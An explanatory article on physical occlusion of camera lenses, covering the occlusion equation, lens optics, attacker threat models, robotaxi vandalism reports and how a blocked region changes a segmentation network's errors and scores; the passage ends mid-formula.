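# Physical occlusion attacks on cameras: how vision systems degrade and what can be restored

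## What does it mean to block part of a camera's view?

Camera occlusion is the loss of part of an image because something on or near the lens, its cover or the sensor blocks or distorts light. Examples include mud on a car's reversing camera, spray paint on a surveillance dome, a crack in a cover glass, and dust that a lander's thrusters blow onto its own optics. The occlusion may be accidental or a deliberate attempt to make the camera fail. Either way, some pixels carry less information about the scene than they should, or none. The software that receives this image is now usually a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples.

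### From the scene to the network

Light from a scene passes through a transparent cover, if the camera has one, and then through the lens. Cameras on buildings and vehicles usually have a cover (Eigen, 2013, *Restoring an Image*). *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can go wrong with each part of a car camera. Dust, mud, raindrops, ice, condensation and scratches all affect the front of the lens. Dirt can also settle between the lens elements, where a wiper can't reach it.

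A mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters sits behind the lens, so each pixel on the sensor measures only one colour. A chip called the image signal processor then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. Dust can land on the sensor, and single pixels can die. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, note that demosaicing spreads a defect to pixels around the broken one.

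The network receives an ordinary grid of colour values, and nothing in it marks the values that came through dirty glass. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that a distance-estimating network treats the streak from a scratched lens like any other part of the picture.

### The occlusion equation

One line of algebra covers most of these cases:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·o

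Here x is the brightness a pixel would have with a clear view, and x' is the brightness the camera records. The occlusion mask m is the share of the scene's light that the obstruction blocks at that pixel, from 0 (clear) to 1 (opaque), and o is the obstruction's own appearance. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, use this form to draw scratches onto a well-known set of driving images.

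The physics behind it comes from Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*. In their model, a layer near the lens dims the light from the scene and adds light by scattering or reflecting it towards the sensor. (They track the fraction of light transmitted, so m is one minus that fraction, after blurring.) To check the model, they projected shifting checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. A black square sends out no light, so any light recorded there must be scatter from the dirt. Under the model, the brightest and darkest values at each pixel should add up to a photograph of the fully lit scene, and they did, with a mean error of 0.6%.

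If a pixel on a scale from 0 to 255 is aimed at a pale wall, it might record a brightness of 200. If opaque dark paint with m = 1 and, say, o = 20 blocks its view, the camera records 20. It would still record 20 if the wall were replaced by a black tyre of brightness 40, because when m = 1 the recorded value doesn't depend on the scene.

Now put a translucent film over the same pixel, with m = 0.4 and o = 150. The wall gives 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 150 = 180, and the tyre gives 84. The gap between them has shrunk from 160 to 96, but it is still there, and anyone who knows m and o can undo the damage: (180 − 60) / 0.6 = 200. At m = 0.95 the gap is only 8, and the same division magnifies every unit of sensor noise twentyfold. So "some light gets through" is a weaker promise than it sounds. (The arithmetic also assumes values proportional to light, which the image signal processor's adjustments only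 roughly preserve.)

*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) divides the matter that soils a lens into opaque (mud, dust, snow) and translucent (water). In the equation, both categories are ranges of m, and a thin coat of dust can have a value well below 1 even though the paper classes dust as opaque.

The occlusion equation fits water drops and scratches imperfectly. A water drop bends light as well as blocking it, so a pixel under the drop receives light from the wrong part of the scene. Kumar and colleagues therefore blur the image before blending in the drops. A scratch can brighten the picture by smearing a headlight into a streak. The formula that He and colleagues use to draw such streaks is the occlusion equation with o set to pure white. But the streak appears only when a bright light strikes the scratch, so m can change from frame to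 frame even though the scratch doesn't move.

### Why a mark on the lens is soft

Each pixel collects a bundle of rays that leaves one point of the scene, fills the lens opening (the aperture) and converges again at the sensor. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) treats this bundle as a cone. A speck on the front of the lens dims a pixel by the fraction of the cone's cross-section that the speck fills. It also dims many neighbouring pixels whose cones pass through it, so the image shows a faint disc in the shape of the aperture rather than a picture of the speck.

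Suppose a small camera has a focal length of 6 mm, an aperture 3 mm wide and pixels 3 micrometres across. It is focused on distant objects through a cover glass 30 mm in front of the lens. A point on the cover spreads into a disc whose width is the aperture times the focal length divided by the distance to the cover, which is 3 × 6 / 30 = 0.6 mm, or 200 pixels. A speck of mud 0.3 mm across fills (0.3 / 3)², or 1%, of a bundle, so m never rises above about 0.01. No round spot narrower than 3 mm can fully black out even one pixel of this camera. A strip of tape 9 mm wide produces a fully dark band 400 pixels wide, with a 200-pixel ramp on either side where m falls from 1 to 0.

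Moving the cover closer to the lens widens the blur. This is why, as Eigen notes, photographers press the camera against a dirty window.

Some lenses don't give this protection. *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines metalenses, which are flat lenses made of structures smaller than a wavelength of light. In a metalens, a change of colour shifts the focus much as a change of distance does. A metalens that keeps distant scenes sharp in every colour will therefore also bring dirt on the cover glass into focus in some colours.

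At the sensor, a shadow has little or no distance over which to spread. A dead pixel has a hard edge, apart from the smearing that demosaicing adds. Dust often rests on a thin filter just in front of the pixels, and its shadow softens as the aperture opens, according to the patent *Removal of Image Artifacts from Sensor Dust* (Lin, Guo and Zhou, 2016). The blur is roughly the gap between filter and pixels divided by the f-number (focal length over aperture width), so a gap of half a millimetre gives about 0.02 mm of blur at f/22 and 0.05 mm at f/11. In *Using Sensor Dirt for Toolmark Analysis of Digital Photographs*, Olivier (2008) measured five marks that were between 6 and 54 pixel rows high at f/32. At f/22, two of them were too faint for the method to detect.

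Researchers often simulate occlusion by painting a black rectangle on a clean image, which sets m to 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and o to 0. This is a fair approximation of the middle of a wide strip of tape or a dead block of sensor, but a crude one for most dirt. A real smear leaves detail visible at lower contrast, a mark on an ordinary lens has no hard edge, and mud in sunlight isn't black. The rectangle can therefore make a test too harsh because it deletes that detail, and too easy because a crisp black box is probably simpler to detect than a soft brown haze.

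Better simulators exist. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test kit for robots that map their surroundings as they move, draws lens dirt as dark, out-of-focus spots of adjustable size and opacity. Kumar and colleagues soften the edges of masks taken from a dataset of soiled lenses. The choice of simulator matters for remedies as well as tests, because most deep-learning methods for cleaning up images taken through dirty glass learned from synthetic examples, according to *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025).

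### Labelling every pixel, and scoring the labels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. The classes are fixed in advance and normally don't include "blocked", so a standard network will label pixels covered by mud as whichever class scores highest, such as road or sky.

The usual measure of success is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of pixels correctly assigned to that class divided by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to it. The mean over all classes is mIoU.

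For example, an image might have 80 road pixels and 20 car pixels. If mud covers 10 of each, and the network labels the whole patch as road and everything else correctly, 90 of the 100 labels are right. Road IoU is 80/90, or 0.89, because ten car pixels were labeled as road. Car IoU is 10/20, or 0.50. The mIoU is 0.69, well below the 90% pixel accuracy, because mIoU weights both classes equally even though the car has fewer pixels.

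Now suppose the mud also upsets the labels beside it, so that 5 of the 10 car pixels in clear view turn into road as well. The score depends on which pixels one counts:

| Pixels scored | Correct labels | Road IoU | Car IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 85 | 80/95 = 0.84 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.55 |
| The 80 in view | 75 | 70/75 = 0.93 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.72 |
| The 20 behind the mud | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.25 |

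Visible-region errors are wrong labels on pixels where the scene is still visible, and hidden-region errors are wrong labels on pixels the obstruction covers. A single mIoU for the whole image combines both. For soft-edged marks, separating them also requires a cut-off value of m, and the choice of cut-off changes the scores.

Yoon and colleagues show how much optics alone can change this number. They photographed printed street scenes through three metalenses with dirt in front and ran the same segmentation network on the photos. The lens designed to blur nearby dirt reached an mIoU of 0.67, compared with 0.47 and 0.46 for the other two. Dirt may not explain the whole gap, since at least one of the other lenses also performed worse on clean scenes.

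### What camera occlusion is not

The word "occlusion" more often refers to one object in a scene hiding another. When a parked van hides a pedestrian, the camera is working properly, and "van" is the correct label for those pixels. Mud on the lens isn't part of the scene, so the pixels it covers have no correct scene label. The mud also tends to stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves, which software can use to detect it.

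A printed patch on a stop sign changes the scene, and the camera records that change accurately, so the patch doesn't count as camera occlusion. He et al. point out that an altered sign affects every car that passes it, whereas a damaged lens affects one car wherever it goes. Some attackers put patterned stickers on the lens itself. These count as camera occlusion, although the pattern is meant to mislead the network as well as block light.

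Digital attacks alter pixel values after capture. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) call these "on-signal" attacks and note that they require access to the system and its data. To cover a lens, an attacker only needs to be able to reach it. *REVIVE* (2026), a proposal for repairing images from vandalised car cameras, assumes that the attacker can obstruct one lens but cannot touch the software, the stored frames or the other sensors.

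Blocking a camera's view also differs mathematically from an adversarial attack as usually defined. The usual definition, which Modas and colleagues set out, limits the distortion so that most of the information in the signal survives. An attacker who covers a lens with opaque paint deliberately exceeds that limit, so guarantees that hold only for small changes to an image do not apply.

### Three aims

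"Coping with occlusion" can mean labelling what is visible, estimating what is probably hidden, or determining what is actually hidden. A system can do well at one of these and badly at another.

To label the visible pixels correctly, a network has to keep the mud from causing errors in the rest of the image. Light from the scene still reaches those pixels, so in principle a good enough network could label them as accurately as it would with a clean lens. *SoilingNet* (2019), a paper on detecting dirt on car cameras, contrasts this with the simplest response, switching off every vision algorithm as soon as any dirt appears, even though the algorithms may still work well on clean parts of the image.

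Where m is below 1, software can try to recover the scene from the weakened light. Where m equals 1, the pixel holds no information about the scene, so its content has to be guessed from neighbouring pixels, earlier frames, other sensors or general knowledge of what streets look like. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction. They remove the dirt's effect pixel by pixel where some light passes, and leave fully blocked areas to inpainting, which fills a missing region with estimated content. Yoon and colleagues warn that such computational methods tend to hallucinate hidden content. In the 100-pixel example, ten of the labels behind the mud were correct only because the network labelled the whole patch as road and half of it was road.

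Knowing what is hidden means estimating m. This doesn't recover any labels, but it lets the rest of the system identify which labels to distrust. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* argues that a car needs this even if it can wash its own lenses, so that its vision algorithms report more uncertainty in the degraded areas. Translucent soiling makes m harder to estimate because the background still shows through. Guessing what is hidden also depends on knowing where it is. Under *REVIVE*'s rules, when confidence in a repair is low, a car should not treat the repaired image as authoritative and should fall back on its other sensors, drive in a degraded mode or stop.

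## Who might cover or damage a camera, and how?

The cause of an obstruction affects which part of the view disappears, how long it stays hidden and whether anyone notices, although a pixel behind mud records the same value whether a lorry or a person threw the mud. Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and can reach.

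### What an attacker needs

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks that corrupt a sensor's readings with sound, light or electromagnetic signals, and noted that most studies rule out physical access because it could alert the victim. Covering a lens, however, requires little besides physical access. An attacker only has to be within range to spray paint or throw eggs, but must touch the glass to scratch it and open the camera to put dust on the sensor itself. The public can get within arm's reach of a robotaxi at any red light, while a surveillance camera is usually high on a wall.

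An attacker may need no knowledge of the network, since opaque paint blocks the light regardless. Causing a particular wrong label requires much more knowledge. Ideally the attacker has a copy of the network, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Without a copy, an attacker can study an identical device, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a common assumption, or query the system and observe its outputs. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack on networks that detect objects in laser scans. The attackers saw only the networks' final output, yet an object they placed in the scene misled seven models. That attack changed the scene rather than a lens, but it suggests that keeping the weights secret is only partial protection.

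An attacker may aim to blind the camera, degrade its picture or mislead the network. In Xiao and colleagues' terms, blinding is denial of service (the measurement becomes unavailable) and misleading is spoofing (the measurement is wrong but looks legitimate). A segmentation network still labels the painted pixels, so a vandal who meant only to blind the camera also produces false labels, but can't choose which ones. An attacker who merely degrades the picture leaves it usable, which makes it less likely that anyone will clean the lens.

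Xiao and colleagues judge how practical an attack is by the knowledge it requires, its working distance, and the price and size of the equipment. A can of spray paint takes less knowledge to use than a laser rig and is cheaper and smaller, but the laser works from farther away.

A hand over the lens blocks it for seconds, and a scratch lasts until someone replaces the glass. Paint and egg stay until someone washes them off, so how long they block the view depends mostly on how soon the operator notices. Mantini and Shah (2023) write in *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* that an international airport can have more than 3,000 surveillance cameras and a large casino well over 5,000, and that security officers check them periodically. At ten seconds per camera, one pass through 3,000 cameras would take more than eight hours.

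Here is how these assumptions combine for three quite different people:

| | Vandal with paint | Burglar at a surveillance camera | Skilled attacker who knows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Seconds, within spraying distance | Enough reach to cover or turn the camera | Contact with the lens, and time to place a mark precisely |
| Knowledge of the network | None | None | The network itself, or a close copy |
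| Aim | Damage or protest; blinding may be a side effect | Blind the camera during the crime | A particular wrong output |
| Cost | A few dollars | A few dollars | A cheap mark, but expensive expertise |
| Duration | Until someone cleans the lens | Minutes are enough | As long as the mark goes unnoticed |
| Does the operator notice? | Probably, and the vandal may not care | Probably, but perhaps too late | The attack depends on nobody noticing |

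Image restoration does little against the burglar. The owner wants to know what the person behind the tape is doing, but the camera records nothing about that where the tape fully blocks the view (m = 1). A prompt alarm is therefore far more useful than a plausible picture of an empty corridor. A robotaxi hit with paint must drive or stop safely using whatever parts of the view remain usable. The skilled attacker may never trigger an alarm that detects large dark areas, and may also have studied the alarm.

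### Covered, defocused and moved

Surveillance researchers have worked on blocked cameras since at least 2006. Their term is camera tampering, which Mantini and Shah divide into three classes.

- **Covered:** something blocks the view. A person may have done it, but so may dust on an outdoor lens or foliage growing in front of the camera.
- **Defocused:** the picture is blurred because the focus is wrong. Someone may have changed it, or a day/night camera may have failed to refocus when it switched modes.
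- **Moved:** the camera points somewhere else, because a person turned it or because of strong wind.

The occlusion equation describes only covered tampering. Gaibotti, Marchisio and colleagues, in *Tampering Detection In Low-Power Smart Cameras*, give simple models for the other two. If y is the clean image, a defocused camera records

z(x) = Σ y(s)·h(x, s) + noise

where the sum runs over points s in the clean image and h(x, s) is the weight that point s has at pixel x. Defocus mixes light between pixels without blocking it. For a moved camera, z is simply w plus noise, where w is the view from the new position. A moved camera may take a perfectly good picture of the wrong place. A segmentation network could then label every pixel of a blank wall correctly, and score a high mIoU, while the door that the camera should be watching is out of view.

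The term "tampering" is slightly misleading because it also covers natural causes. Gaibotti and colleagues show raindrops blurring a picture, snow covering part of one, and wind shifting a camera, and point out that an attacker can get the same results by spraying a liquid on the lens or by occluding or moving the device. A single frame contains only brightness values, which depend on the obstruction and the scene, regardless of whether anyone meant to interfere with the camera.

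The speed at which a camera becomes blocked is limited evidence of the cause. Dust builds up over weeks, whereas spray paint appears between one frame and the next. But so does a splash from a passing lorry, and the battery-powered cameras that Gaibotti and colleagues design for may take less than one picture a minute, which is too few to distinguish a sudden change from a slightly slower one. Weather records or a second camera watching the first would help more.

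Dirt and paint can produce matching images, so tests with ordinary dirt are informative about paint. They are much less informative about an attacker who chooses where to put it. A smear that covers a random 10% of the image will hide a small, distant pedestrian about one time in ten. But pedestrians usually appear in certain parts of the image, and an attacker who knows which parts can hide them much more often with the same amount of mud. Average accuracy over random dirt can therefore understate the harm from a deliberate smear of the same size, even if the attacker knows nothing about neural networks.

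### Damage to the lens, housing and sensor

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) gives a more detailed taxonomy of faults in a self-driving car's outward-facing sensors: cameras, radar, and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. It sorts faults by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, where several causes interact. It does not cover intent, so the last column below is an inference from how each fault arises.

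| Fault | Part affected | Category | Could an attacker cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, dirt or insects on the protective window | Cover or lens | Environmental | Yes, even from a distance |
| Fractured lens | Lens | Hardware | Yes, by impact |
| Blur from a focusing error | Lens | Calibration | Yes, if the focus control is exposed |
| Water inside the housing | Housing | Environmental | Yes, by damaging the housing or its seals |
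| Corroded seals | Housing | Environmental | Unlikely; salt and humidity do this slowly |
| Dust on the image sensor | Sensor | Environmental | Not without opening the camera |
| Pixels damaged by intense light | Sensor | Hardware | Yes, possibly without touching the camera |
| Individual dead pixels | Sensor | Hardware | Unlikely as a deliberate choice |
| Camera out of line with the other sensors | Mounting | Calibration | Yes, by force |

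Most easy attacks are on the front of the camera, where an ordinary lens blurs the edges of the mark. Sharp-edged faults occur at the sensor, which is much harder to reach except with light. Possenti and colleagues list permanent pixel damage from strong external sources such as LiDAR lasers. This damage also fits Xiao and colleagues' framework, in which a signal of the right kind but excessive strength pushes a sensor outside its working range. Paint doesn't fit that framework, because the sensor in a painted-over camera still works normally and accurately records the light that reaches it.

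The three tampering classes fall under different headings here. A dirty window is an environmental fault, while wrong focus and misalignment are calibration faults. Mud is also an environmental fault, but cracks are a hardware fault. Possenti and colleagues place hardware faults mainly under ISO 26262, a standard for malfunctioning electronics, and environmental ones under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the conditions. If a vandal threw mud at one camera and a stone at another, the damage could go into separate safety analyses.

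A crack can also let in moisture, which condenses and then bends and scatters light in complicated ways, so an attacker who cracks a cover on a dry day may cause a worse fault on the next wet one. Possenti and colleagues supply software that adds faults like these to recorded driving data, with 41 routines for cameras. Each fault with a graded effect has four severity levels, from mild to extreme, but nobody has yet calibrated those levels against damaged hardware. The levels are therefore the designers' estimates, and the software can show which faults a network is sensitive to but not how often a real crack would defeat it.

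### What has happened on the road

Vandalism of robotaxis is easy to document, but confirmed cases of a blocked camera are not.

The best-reported recent case is in Denver, where police link one man to at least 30 eggings of Waymo robotaxis since the company began service there in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He stops his car in front of a robotaxi, hems it in with traffic cones and throws eggs (Tangermann, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, 2026). *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) traces his car to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing firm, so he may have a commercial grievance.

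Tangermann's article explains that the cars treat traffic cones as marking no-go zones, which fits the Denver case better than its description of people "simply obstructing their cameras with traffic cones". A cone on the road traps a car because the cameras see it correctly. An egg on a camera window would be a real occlusion, but the article mentions no such hit. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because there was "no damage", which is evidence against a cracked or scratched lens but doesn't rule out a smear that washes off. Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000. That is about $290 per incident if the figure covers only the seven eggings in October, or under $70 if it covers all thirty.

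Two cases from July 2026 are even less informative about cameras. In Los Angeles, police arrested a man over an alleged attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood that a bystander filmed (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a San Francisco passenger stuck in a Waymo during an act of vandalism. Both were attacks on a car as a whole, and neither is a confirmed camera occlusion.

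Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Apple's 2023 report, quoted in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026), lists 11 disengagements in which "the test vehicle sensor field of view was obstructed". Apple's cars drove more than 450,000 miles in that period, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Apple ramps up its autonomous driving efforts in California, US*, so this happened about once every 41,000 miles.

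But the wording is "sensor", not "camera", and it doesn't give a cause, which could be mud on the sensor or a parked lorry blocking its view. The other real events that Nyberg and colleagues discuss are three Waymo collisions in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid another road user from a car whose sensors were working. The 11 Apple cases are evidence of obstructed views, but they can't be counted as blocked lenses, let alone attacks.

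The reporting system makes this hard to resolve. The form, California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), has one row per event and a free-text column for the cause. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a study of these records, had to derive its own list of causes from the testers' descriptions. Its most common causes include "inaccurate object detection" and "hardware issue", and a smeared lens could plausibly be listed under either. A smear that nobody noticed wouldn't be recorded. Vandalism may go into a separate file, since California DMV (2023) also takes incident reports by email, including descriptions of injuries and property damage.

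The public record supports the claim that people attack robotaxis, sometimes repeatedly and at little cost. It doesn't show how often they block a camera, and none of these incidents involved a skilled attacker trying to mislead a neural network.

### One camera, intact software, a fixed pattern

Studies of camera occlusion often assume that the attacker targets only one camera, doesn't tamper with the software, and leaves a mark that stays in place. REVIVE, for example, makes the first two assumptions.

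It is reasonable to assume that one egg blocks one camera, which is a small part of a robotaxi's equipment. One Waymo had 29 cameras, according to the title of Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). Covering all 29 would take time, and the remaining cameras would film the attempt. But a single splash can hit cameras that are close together. If each camera had a 1% chance of being dirty, a given pair would both be dirty one time in 10,000 if the chances were independent, but one time in 100 if the same splash always reached both.

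LiDAR and radar can be affected too, because mud can coat their windows. Possenti and colleagues warn that systems combining several sensors often assume that the sensors fail independently. Any result showing that other cameras or sensors compensate for a blocked one depends on the others being clean. Such results don't help a lone surveillance camera, which has no second view to use.

An attacker may need to block only one camera. If a car stops when a lens is covered, which may well be the safest response, someone who wants to stop robotaxis can do it with a handful of mud, as the man in Denver did with cones.

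Of the three assumptions, intact software is the most likely to hold when the attacker is a vandal or burglar. Gupta and Passerone distinguish attacks on a system's data, its model and its input, and covering a lens affects only the input. A better-equipped attacker might combine methods. Xiao and colleagues mention studies in which the attacker also plants malware on the victim's device, though its purpose there is to read the sensor's data. Accidents can also make the assumption false. Water that enters a damaged housing can short-circuit the electronics, and in Possenti and colleagues' simulation of a crashed camera driver, the system keeps receiving the last good frame. A dirt detector would not flag that frame because it looks clean. Methods that estimate the occlusion mask, measure the network's uncertainty or repair the image from stored frames all need working software and current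 frames.

A dried splash or a crack leaves a fixed pattern, so Possenti and colleagues' software keeps such marks in the same place from frame to frame. The pattern is much less fixed for water, which runs, and for a cracked lens with condensation, where the crack stays still but the moisture around it changes. Scratches also vary, because the streaks they cause appear and disappear with the headlights.

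Two kinds of remedy depend heavily on this assumption. Software that detects dirt by its stillness will miss marks that move or flicker. Other software fills in the blocked area from earlier frames, since on a moving car the area now behind the mud may have been in clear view a moment ago. This second method helps a fixed surveillance camera much less, because frames from before the attack show the wall behind the paint but not a person who has since walked in front of that wall.

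## How does a missing region change a segmentation network's errors?

A mark on the lens can cause a segmentation network to make errors both behind the mark and around it. The image doesn't show what is behind the mark, so the network's labels there are guesses. The pixels around the mark are intact, but the network has lost some of the surroundings it normally uses to label them. For example, a grey strip at the side of a street could be road or sidewalk, and the cars parked along it help distinguish the two. If mud covers the cars, the network may label the strip differently, even though the strip's pixels are unchanged.

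Networks also make mistakes through a clean lens, so what matters is how many more appear once the mark is there.

### Guessing what is behind the mark

Using the surroundings to guess what a spot hides works best for large, continuous things. If road surrounds a small spot, the hidden area is probably road. But a pedestrian entirely behind the spot leaves no trace in the rest of the picture, except perhaps a shadow.

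*M²-Occ* (2026) studies networks that combine several cameras around a car to estimate what occupies each small block of space nearby. With the rear camera missing, adding the paper's method for filling the gap to a network raised its IoU for the drivable surface from 28.1% to 34.2%, but lowered it for pedestrians from 8.7% to 6.0% and for traffic cones from 7.4% to 5.5%. IoU can fall because the network misses objects or because it puts them in the wrong place, and these figures don't separate the two errors.

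The network's guess for a missing region doesn't have to match the surroundings, either. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that when solid colour filled part of an image, the network treated the block as a separate object, since it had to give those pixels some class. A strip of tape could therefore be labelled as an object rather than as more road. Training also changes the guesses. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) reports that a network trained on soiled images could label some of the scene behind the dirt, though less reliably than through a clean lens.

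### How the effect reaches pixels in clear view

A segmentation network processes an image in layers, each of which calculates a set of numbers, or features, for every position. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, usually 3 × 3, over the image. At each position, it multiplies nine input values by the nine weights and adds up the results. One blocked pixel therefore changes the output at its own position and the eight around it. The next layer takes those outputs as its inputs, so the change spreads to a 5 × 5 square. After L layers, the square is 2L + 1 pixels wide. In a network with only ten such layers, the square is 21 pixels wide, and every pixel outside it gets the same label it would have had through a clean lens.

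This square contains every pixel whose receptive field includes the mark. Real networks have receptive fields much larger than 21 pixels, partly because they shrink the image. After four halvings of the resolution, neighbouring positions are 16 original pixels apart, so a single 3 × 3 filter reaches 16 original pixels in each direction. Dilated convolution also enlarges the field by spreading out the filter's nine weights. With a spacing of 12 on the same shrunken grid, one layer reaches 12 × 16 = 192 original pixels in each direction.

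Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, describe how segmentation networks came to use more context. The first fully convolutional networks used only limited context around each pixel, which reduced their accuracy. Later designs brought in more context through dilated convolution, pooling and attention, all of which improved the labels on clean images.

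Pooling averages features over a large area, sometimes the whole image, and passes the average to every position. In the 100-pixel image from earlier, with 80 road pixels and 20 car pixels, a feature that is 1 on car pixels and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.20. If a mark hides half the car and the feature is 0 behind the mark, the average drops to 0.10. Every pixel in the image receives this lower average, however far it is from the mark. PSPNet, a convolutional network, pools over areas of several sizes.

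Attention is the most flexible of these mechanisms, and the hardest to predict. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, set out the standard calculation. From the features at each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up over all positions, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and then

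A = QKᵀ / √d,  M = softmax(A),  y = MV

Here d is the length of a key. Row i of A holds one score for each position in the image, measuring how well that position's key matches position i's query. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total of these results, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The new feature at position i is the weighted average of the values at all positions.

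Suppose a car pixel in the 100-pixel image has a score of 3 against each of the 20 car positions and 0 against each of the 80 road positions. Since e³ is about 20.1, the car positions have 402 of a total of 482, or 83% of the weight. Now a mark covers 10 car and 10 road positions. What happens next depends on how the mark scores:

| Score of the covered positions | Weight on the visible car | Weight on the mark |
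|---|---|---|
| −5 | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% |

With a score of −5, the mark contributes almost nothing to the pixel's new feature, and with a score of 3, it contributes most of it. The formula doesn't include distance, so the result is the same whether the mark is next to the pixel or in the opposite corner. In practice, though, a network can learn to favour nearby positions, because its features usually carry some information about location. Attention can therefore spread damage across the whole picture, but it can also limit the damage by giving the mark a low score.

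The receptive field defined this way includes every pixel that could influence a label, however weakly. Yuan and colleagues measured which pixels do so in practice. They calculated how sensitive the network's output for the central pixel was to a small change in each input pixel, then averaged the results over 1,000 images. The sensitive area was fairly small in a network without attention, moderate in one that applies attention only within local windows, and almost the whole image in one with global attention. Opaque paint can change pixels by a large amount, so these maps are a more reliable guide to where its effect can spread than to how strong it will be. Patches designed to cause errors exploit the same sensitivity to distant pixels. Nakka and Salzmann found that theirs barely affected a simple convolutional network but changed labels far away in networks that use more context.

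### One image, several scores

Suppose the mark again hides 10 car and 10 road pixels in the 100-pixel example, and the network labels all 20 as road. It also labels 4 of the 10 visible car pixels as road, because half the car is hidden. The table shows this result scored in two ways, along with what the whole-image score would be if the network had labelled those 4 pixels correctly.

| What is scored | Road IoU | Car IoU | mIoU |
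|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pixels | 80/94 = 0.85 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.58 |
| The 80 visible pixels only | 70/74 = 0.95 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.77 |
| All 100 pixels, without the context errors | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.69 |

Eliminating every context error would raise the score on visible pixels from 0.77 to 1, but the whole-image score only from 0.58 to 0.69, which would seem to leave most of the problem unsolved. A reader can't tell from the 0.58 alone how much of the loss a better network could recover.

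Whether hidden pixels are scored can also change which network ranks higher. A hypothetical second network has learned that cars usually fill that part of the picture. It labels all 20 hidden pixels correctly but mislabels 7 of the 10 visible car pixels as road. Over all pixels, its car IoU is 13/20 and its road IoU is 80/87, for an mIoU of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the first network. Over visible pixels only, its mIoU is 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the first. Which network is better depends on whether the user wants a complete map of the scene or reliable labels on what the camera can see.

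"Visible only" isn't a single rule either. *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026), a benchmark of segmentation networks on medical images, compares each prediction with three targets: the whole tumour, the part in view and the part that a surgical tool covers. It recommends the part in view as the main measure of robustness. But it counts any prediction that extends under the tool as a false positive, whereas the table above leaves hidden pixels out altogether. Under the benchmark's rule, the second network's ten correct guesses about the hidden car become ten mistakes, and its car IoU falls to 3/20, or 0.15. (The benchmark itself uses the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, but the effect is similar.)

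That penalty makes sense for a surgical tool, which is an object in the scene with its own correct label, but less sense for mud on a lens. For mud, it is probably better to leave the hidden pixels out of the main score and score the network's guesses about them separately.

Without such a split, even a clear trend is hard to interpret. *Re-coding for Uncertainties* (2025) tested networks that combine an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness. It covered part of both inputs with blocks from 50 × 50 to 250 × 250 pixels, and every method did worse as the block grew. But a bigger block leaves more pixels to guess, so a score for the whole image would normally fall even if every visible label stayed the same. Block size also affected the ranking of two competing networks, with CMNeXt doing better on small blocks and CMX on large ones.

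### Fourteen driving networks with half the image damaged

The most direct measurements of visible-region error come from Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (2026). They damaged parts of the 500 validation images in Cityscapes, a standard set of driving scenes, and scored 14 networks separately on the damaged and undamaged parts. Twelve of the networks are mainly convolutional, and the other two are versions of SegFormer, a transformer (a network built around attention).

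Each damaged image follows the formula

x_M = c(x)·M + x·(1 − M)

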